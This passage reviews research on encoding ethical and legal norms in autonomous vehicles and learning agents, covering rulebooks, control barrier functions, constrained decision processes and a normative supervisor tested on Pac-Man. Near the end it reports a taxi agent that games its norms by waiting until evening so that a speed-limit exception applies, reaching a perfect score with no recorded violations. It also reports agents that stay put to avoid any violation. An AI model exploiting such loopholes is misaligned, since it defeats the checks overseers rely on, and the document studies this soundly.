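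*Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation* uses constraints for a similar purpose. It proposes a setting that helps people feel in control of an automated car, based on virtual boundaries that govern the distance between two cars. The researchers simulated how steering limits and these boundaries affect safety and comfort during overtaking. They describe the approach as deontological, but an adjustable boundary is an unusual kind of duty. If the people in one car can narrow the gap, the people in the other car share the risk without having agreed to it.

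The controller in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) has two levels. The upper level learns to set targets for the car's motion, using a cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. Its training gives extra emphasis to rare, dangerous events. The lower level turns the targets into smooth driving with standard methods such as PID control, which corrects an error according to its present size, accumulated total and rate of change.

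The paper aims especially to protect pedestrians and cyclists, but such a cost function again needs estimates of how badly a crash would injure someone. If those estimates accounted for helmets, the car could learn to hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a car following a slow cyclist on a road where double solid yellow lines make overtaking illegal. After a few seconds, a human driver takes over and passes. The framework scores the paths the car might take using separate mathematical functions for the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers.

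Keeping the functions separate lets an engineer see who loses from each choice. Staying behind the cyclist obeys the policymakers' rule but delays the passengers. The cyclist may prefer that the car cross the lines and pass at a distance rather than follow her for a kilometre. A single cost for breaking traffic law would not account for her.

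## How can a controller rank rules that conflict?

A car with separate scores for lawmakers, cyclists and passengers still has to choose a path. It could combine the scores into one, but then somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth an extra metre of space for a cyclist. Alternatively, engineers can rank the rules, so that a lower rule matters only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking method they used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

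A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, though some rules may be unranked against each other. Each rule is a violation metric, a function that takes a whole course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. The framework of Censi and colleagues has no concept of infeasibility, so even when every option breaks a rule, the car must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

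### Breaking a rule as little as possible

A rule has to specify what a car should do when it can't obey the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest metric is 0 if the car never exceeds the limit and 1 if it does. Under this metric, a second at 46 km/h scores the same as an hour at 90, and a car that has exceeded the limit once gains nothing by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the most the car exceeded the limit. By the second measure, ten seconds at 46 km/h score 10 and ten seconds at 90 score 450.

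For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then still helps when a car can't avoid hitting somebody, because halving its speed cuts the energy to roughly a quarter. But this metric also contains a moral judgement. If the energy grows with the square of the speed, hitting four people at 5 metres per second counts as being as bad as hitting one person at 10. Ranking the rules doesn't remove trade-offs like this one, because they arise within a single rule.

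### Four paths past an obstacle

In the main example, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible paths. Path a runs up against the obstacle. Path b stays within the lane and passes close to the obstacle. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but d is a longer detour. Three of the four metrics are either 0 or 1 to keep the example simple.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
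|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage is the highest rule and length is the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, unranked against each other.

The ranking of rules determines a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less than y does. Outcome x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

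Path b is longer than a but better, because it avoids the blockage, which matters more than length. Paths c and d leave the lane, but they also beat a because they avoid the blockage. Path c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Paths b and c can't be compared because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore eliminates a and d and leaves the choice between b and c open.

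A planner that needs a definite answer has to rank the two middle rules:

- With lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a.
- With clearance above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a.

When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the controller compares outcomes lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. A lower-ranked rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it. Censi and colleagues tested lane keeping and clearance in both orders on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first.

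### Adding detail without reversing earlier choices

Censi and colleagues want a base rulebook that different countries or manufacturers can extend. They allow three operations:

- *Priority refinement* adds a ranking between rules that had none, as in the two versions above.
- *Aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. The merged score must rise whenever either of the original scores rises.
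- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others.

They prove that if x was strictly better than y under the old rulebook, it remains strictly better after any of these operations. This is why a new rule has to go at the bottom, where it can only break ties. One of their rare cases is a rule against scaring farm animals. At the top of the rulebook, it could keep a car behind an obstacle indefinitely because of a nervous horse further along the road.

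The theorem lets a regulator rank some rules and leave other rankings to manufacturers. If the regulator ranked blockage above lane keeping and left clearance unranked against lane keeping, no manufacturer using the three operations could make a car prefer path a. But the guarantee covers only the metrics as written. Somebody still has to choose the distance at which a car counts as too close, and Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from data to suit the local driving culture.

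### Choosing which car to hit

A rulebook can also distinguish collisions by fault. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and was bound to hit one of them. The violation metric was the car's expected speed at impact.

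When all collisions counted equally, the planner made the car swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else causes. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, at a higher speed than if it had swerved but without being at fault.

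Many people would accept that trade when the difference in speed is small, but under strict priority the size of the difference doesn't matter. With only these two collision rules, a car would hit a jaywalker at full speed to avoid scraping a parked van through its own fault. Ranking a rule about injuries to people above both would prevent this, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of the hierarchy they sketch for a robotic taxi. But fault would then affect the choice only between crashes that are equally harmful to people, which would rarely happen.

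### Relaxing the lowest rules first

The planner in these experiments compares possible paths. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead builds rule priorities into the calculation of steering and acceleration. It enforces the rules with control barrier functions, which keep a system within a limit by restricting how fast it may approach that limit.

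Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a person standing in the road. Let b be the distance to the person minus 2, so the car complies as long as b is zero or more. The controller requires

ḃ + kb ≥ 0

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and k is a positive constant. If the car drives straight at the person with speed v, then ḃ is −v, so v can be at most kb. With k = 0.5 per second, the car may do 10 metres per second when it is 22 metres away, 5 when it is 12 metres away and 1 when it is 4 metres away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the limit, so a car that starts on the safe side stays there. Real controllers can't set speed directly, so Xiao and colleagues use a higher-order version that applies the same idea to the rate of change of acceleration.

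A controller can't satisfy every rule if the car can't brake hard enough or the rules conflict. Xiao and colleagues handle this by sorting the rules into groups of equal rank, putting the groups in a strict order, and relaxing the least important rules first. With three groups, their algorithm first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest group, then the middle group alone, then both, and only then the highest group. Relaxed rules still carry penalties, so the car breaks them no more than it needs to. The algorithm never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking.

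Each added group doubles the number of combinations. Censi and colleagues expect a complete set of driving rules to need about a dozen groups, and twelve groups would give 4,096 combinations. The algorithm also optimises one short interval at a time, so it may break a rule that a controller that planned further ahead could have kept.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in simulation with eight rules. In the first scenario, the car at normal speed could not keep the required distance from both a parked vehicle and a moving one. The required distances shrink as the car slows down, so the algorithm relaxed the minimum speed rule, which had the lowest priority, and kept all the others.

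In the third scenario, somebody was getting out of a parked vehicle ahead. The algorithm again relaxed only the minimum speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the best possible result under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. They also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, and the car drove around the vehicle. They had to override their ranking because it put lane keeping above speed, so no amount of waiting could justify even a small move out of the lane. If the two rules were swapped, the car would leave its lane for the slightest gain in speed.

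Sometimes rewriting the rule is enough. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write rules in a formal language for statements about time. In their example, a vehicle has broken down in the car's lane, and one requirement is that the car eventually returns to that lane. Of five paths, the one that passes the vehicle and then returns ranks best, ahead of two that make similar progress but stay out of the lane.

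### Weights against strict priority

Weighted sums and strict priority fail in opposite ways. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers comes up behind a cyclist and should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing. It can pass now or wait five seconds for the road to widen. We can assign illustrative weights of 100 to each metre short of 1.5 metres and 1 to each second each passenger loses.

| Option | Missing space | Passengers' lost time | Weighted total |
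|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.5 metres | 1 metre | 0 | 100 |
| Pass at 1.49 metres | 0.01 metres | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 200 seconds | 200 |

If the bus can pass only at 0.5 metres, the weighted controller passes, because 40 trivial delays outweigh one serious danger. A controller that gives strict priority to the cyclist's space waits. If the bus can pass at 1.49 metres, the weighted controller sensibly passes, but the strict-priority controller still waits, even if gaining one more centimetre takes an hour.

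Raising the first weight to 1,000 gives sensible answers in both cases. But if the wait is 30 seconds, the passengers lose 1,200 seconds in total and the bus squeezes past the cyclist again. Halder and colleagues point out that, in general, no set of weights reproduces a strict order. However large the weight on the higher rule, a loss under a lower rule can outweigh a small enough violation of it.

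The problem disappears if violations are measured in a limited number of steps. Suppose the violation of each of three rules is scored from 0 to 9. Written side by side with the highest rule first, the scores form a single number. A path that scores 0, 2 and 9 becomes 29, and one that scores 0, 3 and 0 becomes 30. The first path has the lower number, so the controller chooses it, as strict priority requires. Halder and colleagues do this with binary digits, which lets an ordinary solver minimise one number. Rounding also turns most very small differences into ties, although two nearly identical violations can still round to different scores.

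Strict priority takes time to compute, because the usual method solves a separate optimisation problem for each level. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) therefore use weights instead in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with penalties that differ by orders of magnitude, and solves a single problem ten times a second. They acknowledge that this gives only a "priority bias", because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

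The controller squares each violation before multiplying it by a penalty weight. With an invented weight of 10,000, a shortfall of a metre adds a penalty of 10,000, but a shortfall of a centimetre adds only 1. This works well for the bus because serious breaches are penalised heavily and trivial ones hardly at all. The drawback is that the controller always allows the car to break a safety rule very slightly.

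Hajieghrary and colleagues simulated 150 recorded traffic scenes and compared the controller with a replay of the human drivers. The controller's average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower, but its compliance was 2.3 points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, but the longest took 104, slightly more than the 100 available. The controller also records how far it breaks each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can check which rules it broke.

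### Thresholds and groups

A controller can also stop trivial violations from dominating by ignoring them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives every rule a measure of risk and a threshold. A plan breaks the rule only by the amount that its risk exceeds the threshold. If the bus may come up to 5 centimetres too close, passing at 1.49 metres counts as full compliance, so the bus goes ahead.

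In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above both traffic flow and comfort.

| Car's action | Chance of a collision | Square of impact speed | Metres out of lane | Flow violation | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
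| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep going, move over | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the best action is to keep going. If the designer accepts only a lower chance, the car brakes hard, since moving over would break the lane rule. If the designer also tolerates a metre's deviation from the lane, the car moves over. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so the car's action changes only because the thresholds do.

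With a threshold, the same problem occurs at a different distance. If the bus could pass at 1.44 metres, it would be one centimetre beyond its 5-centimetre tolerance and would wait as long as before. Thresholds can also change what a rule means. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a car merging onto a highway under a rule that it should keep three seconds from the vehicles in front and behind. The threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst simulated cases, so an average gap of one second in those cases counts as compliance. The algorithm found its final path within 22 milliseconds, not counting the time spent simulating the other drivers to estimate the risks.

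Engineers can also group rules of equal rank, keeping strict priority for the few distinctions that deserve it and allowing trade-offs within each group. They must then decide how to combine the scores in a group, and weights are the obvious way. When Censi and colleagues merged a rule about changing lanes near a junction with one about smooth turning, the planned path depended on the constant they chose for turning.

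Taking the worst score in the group avoids weights but ignores every violation except the largest. The merging experiment combines the front and rear gaps this way. Suppose one plan leaves both gaps 2.5 seconds too short and another leaves only the front gap 2.5 seconds too short. The second plan is better, and the original rulebook ranks it higher. But the worst score is 2.5 for both, so they tie, and the comfort rule may select the plan that crowds two drivers instead of one. The theorem about refinements doesn't cover this case because the worst score doesn't always rise when one of the original scores does.

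### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues estimate that covering the full traffic code of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, compared with about 15 in nuTonomy's own code. They consider every priority below human safety open to discussion. They argue that national or global regulations, informed by public debate, should set the priorities about safety and liability instead of engineers, and that manufacturers can choose the rest.

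Engineers rank rules differently when they decide for themselves. In the merging experiment, keeping a time gap to other vehicles ranks above comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues put the time gap in their lowest tier, below comfort, although they have a separate safety rule against collisions. Asking the public may not produce a single ranking either, since Wongpiromsarn cites research that found people disagree about the best way to drive.

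Some recent proposals make the ranking of rules more flexible. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, lets the priorities between groups of rules change with the situation, for example when an emergency vehicle is involved, and proposes adjusting them with data. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) starts with the concerns ranked in a legal guideline. If the other party's vulnerability becomes legally relevant, the designer can split the concern about collisions in two and put collisions with highly vulnerable parties first. This keeps the car's priorities close to a text that lawyers can read, but where the guideline gives no clear priority, somebody else still has to make the choice.

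Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the basic rulebook and a designer could then add the measures of risk and the thresholds. But the designer's thresholds could reverse the regulator's ranking of two options. Suppose the regulator ranks space for cyclists above delay, and a bus can pass a cyclist either slowly and 10 centimetres too close, or quickly and 20 centimetres too close. Under the regulator's rulebook, the slower pass is strictly better. If the designer adds a threshold that allows violations of up to 30 centimetres, both passes comply and the quicker one ranks higher. Adding a threshold is not one of the three safe operations, so a regulator who wants its ranking to hold has to set the thresholds too.

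## How can an agent that plans or learns be kept within norms?

A rulebook can rank the paths past an obstacle because a planner can list them and predict where each one leads. But a care robot makes thousands of choices in a shift, and many of the results depend on chance. Its designer can't list every possible sequence of events, so the robot needs a way to choose an action in any situation it meets.

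Engineers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters, such as a promise. A policy π tells the agent which action to take in each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it:

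V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E means the average over everything that might happen, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

If the designer knows all the probabilities, a computer can calculate the best policy. Otherwise the agent can use reinforcement learning, learning from rewards by trial and error. In a common version, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is −1, the best estimate for the next state is 10 and γ is 1. The target is then −1 + 10 = 9, so an agent that moves a tenth of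 the way raises its estimate to 4.5.

### Buying a way out of a duty

The usual way to teach such an agent a norm is to give it a negative reward for each violation. The difficulty is choosing the size of this penalty, as a small grid shows:

```
S  .  R  .  G
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

A care robot at S has to take a tablet to a patient at G, moving one square at a time up, down or sideways. The # squares are walls. R is a curtained bay where another patient is washing, and the robot has a duty to stay out of it. The robot earns 20 points for the delivery and loses 1 for each step. The route through the bay takes 4 steps, so it is worth 16 points before any penalty. The route around it takes 10 steps and is worth 10 points.

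If the penalty for entering the bay is 5, the shortcut is worth 11 and the way round is worth 10, so the robot goes in. A penalty of 7 reduces the shortcut to 9, and the robot goes round. If the ward manager then raises the deduction for each step to 2 to get faster deliveries, the shortcut is worth 20 − 8 − 7 = 5 and the way round is worth 0. The robot enters the bay again, although nobody has changed the privacy rule.

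A huge penalty can instead stop the robot from doing its job. Suppose each step again subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and on the long way there is a 2% chance that a passing trolley pushes it into another private bay. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 20, so the expected total reward for the long way is −10. If staying at S scores 0, the robot will stay there and never deliver a tablet.

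In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) points out that no fixed penalty is safe if the reward has no upper limit. Cancelling the reward for any step that breaks a norm doesn't work either, because an agent about to lose points would gain from the violation, and two violations in the same step would be penalised no more than one.

### Separating the task from the ethics

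Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep ethics out of the reward altogether. Their agent solves this problem:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

The moral principle ρ classifies every policy as moral or immoral, and the agent follows the best of the moral ones. In the grid, if the principle forbids entering R, the agent must go around it, however large the penalty for each step. Svegliato and colleagues keep the principle separate from the reward because a small change to a reward can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and because with a single reward the designer would have to convert between things that have no common measure.

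The computer finds the policy using occupancy measures, where μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. The value of a policy is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, and linear programming can maximise this sum. An ethical rule adds constraints on μ. Svegliato and colleagues show how to write such constraints for simplified versions of three moral theories.

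Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it. The designer lists a set F of forbidden states, and a policy π is moral if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one of them, that is, if P(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every f in F. If both private bays are forbidden, the 2% chance of a push rules out the way round as well as the shortcut, so the robot again stays at S.

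To encode W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, the designer gives each duty δ a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting it in state s. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty over the whole task is no more than a tolerance τ. An agent that stays within τ can therefore neglect a duty for mere convenience as well as for a stronger duty.

For virtue ethics, the designer supplies records of exemplary behaviour, each a sequence of states and actions. A policy is moral if the agent always does something that an exemplar did in the same state. A robot that copies a considerate nurse will go round the bay, but if it reaches a square where she never stood, no action meets this condition.

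### What ethics costs the task

Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the moral principle and the value of the best policy with it. In the grid without the trolley, the best unrestricted policy is worth 16 from S and the best policy that avoids the bay is worth 10. No other square has a larger difference, so the price of morality is 6 points, or 37.5% of the unrestricted value.

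If the designer uses prima facie duties, with a penalty of 1 for entering the bay and a tolerance of 0.25, the best policy enters the bay on a random quarter of deliveries. Its value from S is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5, so the loss falls to 4.5 points. The patient in the bay loses her privacy one time in four, although the robot never had a competing duty.

The researchers tested the three frameworks on a simulated car crossing a city, where each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic and otherwise had light pedestrian traffic. Without an ethical framework, the car took the shortest route at 10 miles per hour above the speed limit. The table gives the price of morality on three journeys.

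| Framework | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states: speeding | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Forbidden states: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Exemplars who drive cautiously | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Exemplars who also avoid highways and places full of students | 41% | 94% | 30% |

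The second and sixth rows are identical, even before rounding. The cautious exemplars drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is the fastest the longer list of forbidden states allows. The simulations therefore compare the designers' lists more than they compare moral theories. The 94% comes from a long detour, and a designer could cause the same one by adding highways, the school and the college to the forbidden states.

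Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a car follow a set of rules. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at the speed limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and could never drive fast in heavy traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by changing the reward and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. Every policy made with duties obeyed the rules and was as fast as they allowed, while most policies made with rewards either broke the rules or were needlessly slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards. The sample was small, and the task suited the duties method because a tolerance can directly express a rule like "at most once on average".

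### A supervisor that reasons about the rules

A list of forbidden states is hard to write when norms depend on definitions and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if that is safe. To apply these two norms, a program also needs two definitions: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Definitions of the form "A counts as B" are called constitutive norms.

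Neufeld and three colleagues had introduced a normative supervisor in 2021 that does this reasoning while an agent runs. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It turns the current state into facts, such as where each object is. This requires labels for what is true in a state, but no model of what will happen next.
2. It combines the facts with the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties whose rules can have exceptions. The logic has strict rules, defeasible rules, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. A permission that makes an exception to a ban is a defeater. The supervisor also adds strict rules saying that taking one action means not taking any other.
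3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.
5. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores how much of the norm system each one violates and offers only the least bad.

Neufeld tested the supervisor on the game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze while ghosts hunt him. After eating a power pellet, he can eat the frightened ghosts for extra points. The norms forbid this indirectly. They require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and they count eating a person as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost as eating a person, and moving onto a frightened ghost's square as eating it. If a frightened blue ghost is on the square above, the prover derives that Pac-Man must not move up. If the programmer adds a permission to eat blue ghosts,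 the prover no longer derives this ban.

In a small maze with one ghost, an ordinary Q-learning agent ate 851 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor it ate none, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25. The agent had learned to play without the ban on eating ghosts, and the supervisor stepped in only when a violation was one move away. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that drives up to a private road, learns there that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A car that knew the rule beforehand would have taken another route.

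### Learning from the supervisor's verdicts

Neufeld's remedy is to use the supervisor during training as well. The agent receives a negative penalty p whenever it takes an action that the prover shows to be forbidden, and 0 otherwise. It learns two separate estimates for each action, Q_task for the game's rewards and Q_norm for these penalties. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties. The goal is the ethical policy that earns the most task reward.

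One agent combines the estimates by choosing the action with the highest Q_task + w × Q_norm, where w is a weight. The other gives Q_norm strict priority and uses Q_task only to break ties.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty p does not affect which policies are ethical. Ignoring discounting, suppose one policy leads to 0.3 violations on average and another to 0.1. With a penalty of −1, their totals are −0.3 and −0.1. With a penalty of −50, they are −15 and −5. Both totals are 50 times as large, so the second policy is still better.

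This result is enough for the agent with strict priority, but the weighted agent still needs a large enough w. In the grid, it enters the bay whenever w times the size of the penalty is below 6. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof that a suitable weight exists if any ethical policy does, and on a known method for finding it. The designer therefore has to find a large enough w instead of a large enough p. The theorem also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If some violations are worse than others, the ratios between their penalties affect which policy is best.

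Neufeld trained the agents on 9,000 games in the small maze and tested them on 1,000. The two ways of combining the estimates gave identical results.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Ordinary, supervised | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on the norms | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Trained on the norms, supervised | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

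Pac-Man ate the single ghost in the last row by accident, when he collided with it just as he ate the power pellet. This row also shows that almost all of the 142 violations were avoidable. Neufeld's theorem is about optimal policies, and the trained agent had evidently not found one. The ordinary agent probably hadn't either, because it was free to eat ghosts for 200 points each and still scored slightly less than an agent that was not allowed to eat them.

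In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange ghost, both protected by the norms, the ordinary agent ate 1,669 ghosts in 1,000 games. Supervision alone cut this to 43, training alone to 34, and the two together to 21. Training helps here because Pac-Man can get trapped between two frightened ghosts, where every move breaks the norm. The supervisor can then only pick the least bad move, but a trained agent can learn to avoid such traps.

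The larger maze also exposed two weaknesses. First, the agent with strict priority stayed on its starting square, where it had no chance of eating a ghost, just as the robot in the grid stays at S. Second, this maze has too many states for a table of estimates, so the agent calculated its estimates from a few features, and the one that counted ghosts within one step didn't distinguish blue from orange. As a result, the agent kept avoiding both colours when Neufeld permitted it to eat blue ghosts. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. Someone has to choose the features with the norms in mind, which Neufeld says may not be feasible in complex settings.

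### Duties that begin with a breach

Engineers often write safety requirements for learning agents in temporal logic, as statements about what must always or never happen. Neufeld considers temporal logic ideal for simple safety constraints but less suitable for legal and ethical norms, partly because of contrary-to-duty obligations like those in Chisholm's story about Jones. Suppose a care robot must never miss a delivery and must call a nurse if it does. A safety constraint classifies each course of events as either acceptable or unacceptable. Once the robot has missed a delivery, every continuation is unacceptable whether or not the robot calls the nurse, so the constraint gives it no reason to call.

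Norm-guided training runs into the same problem. Say the robot can deliver the tablet, call the nurse or wait. It ought to deliver, and if it doesn't, it ought to call. The supervisor builds its theory before the robot acts, so the theory lacks the fact that would trigger the second duty. Neufeld notes that a programmer can fix this by adding the chosen action to the facts. But under the strict rules, delivering excludes calling and waiting, so the duty to deliver forbids both. The duty to call is a defeasible rule, which the strict rules defeat. Calling and waiting then receive the same penalty, and if waiting saves battery power, a robot that isn't going to deliver will wait.

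The supervisor has a related weakness when norms conflict. If a parent breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, the supervisor counts this as full compliance because the parent is following a stronger duty. That seems right when nobody caused the emergency, but wrong when the agent created the conflict itself, for example by promising to be in two places at once, because a small penalty might teach it not to do so again. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates, but leaves open how to tell the two kinds of conflict apart.

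### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

Neufeld assumes that somebody has already written the norms. Alcaraz's 2026 University of Luxembourg thesis proposes a complete pipeline that also covers where the norms come from. Its agent is based on Neufeld's and learns separate estimates for reward and norm violations, but it replaces the theorem prover with a panel of software "avatars", each representing a stakeholder such as a taxi company or the police.

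The avatars argue about whether an exception applies to a norm. For example, if the norm bans stopping on the road, the taxi company's avatar attacks the ban by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, but accepts that this argument fails if the taxi is out of service. The police avatar attacks the taxi argument if there is a parking space nearby or the road is a fast one. The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process. If a taxi in service stops on the road beside an almost empty car park, the program accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi argument, so the ban applies. The agent receives −1 for a violation. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one is accepted.

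The avatars evaluate only the state that an action leads to, so they don't need to reason about probabilities. After training, the operator can remove them from the agent, which keeps the stakeholders' private information out of the deployed system. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied.

The designer supplies the norms, and can use existing software to detect them in behaviour, contracts or messages. Alcaraz reviews these methods without choosing one. To learn the exceptions, the thesis introduces an algorithm called ARIA, which uses records of what somebody did in different situations. It starts with a single argument for the action, adds attacks one at a time and keeps the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions.

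On six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common statistical classifier. That lead comes entirely from one dataset, on heart disease; on the other five, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the classifier 95.9%. The datasets cover subjects such as wine, flowers and medical diagnosis, so they test prediction rather than the discovery of moral exceptions. A further test used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car should hit. ARIA predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. Its explanation for one choice was that the people spared were crossing legally and both outcomes involved the same number of children.

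Learning exceptions from behaviour is risky, because people break norms. If most drivers in the records speed when the road is empty, ARIA will learn that an empty road is an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz makes a similar objection to another method, which infers duties from recorded behaviour and assumes that nobody in the records misbehaved.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

Alcaraz tested the agent as a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. It had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without using the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. The arguments about exceptions were written by hand, so the test did not cover the whole pipeline. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points. It lost two points because its inputs didn't show exactly when morning would turn into day. In another version, an operator sometimes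 enforced the speed limit even where an exception applied, and the taxi learned to obey.

Alcaraz also let one agent keep any action whose expected violations were within a margin δ of the minimum, instead of only the actions with the fewest. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a piece of pavement to earn a higher reward. Within that limit, reward can again override duties. The margin is also looser than the tolerance that Svegliato and colleagues use, which limits the expected total for the whole task, whereas Alcaraz's algorithm applies the margin anew at every step. An agent allowed one violation now may therefore be allowed another at the next step.

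The most revealing failure came in a version of the test where waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. Under the avatars' rules, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit. The taxi learned to wait until evening before driving fast, and earned the highest possible score of 140.5 with no violations. An engineer who checked only the violation count would have found nothing wrong.

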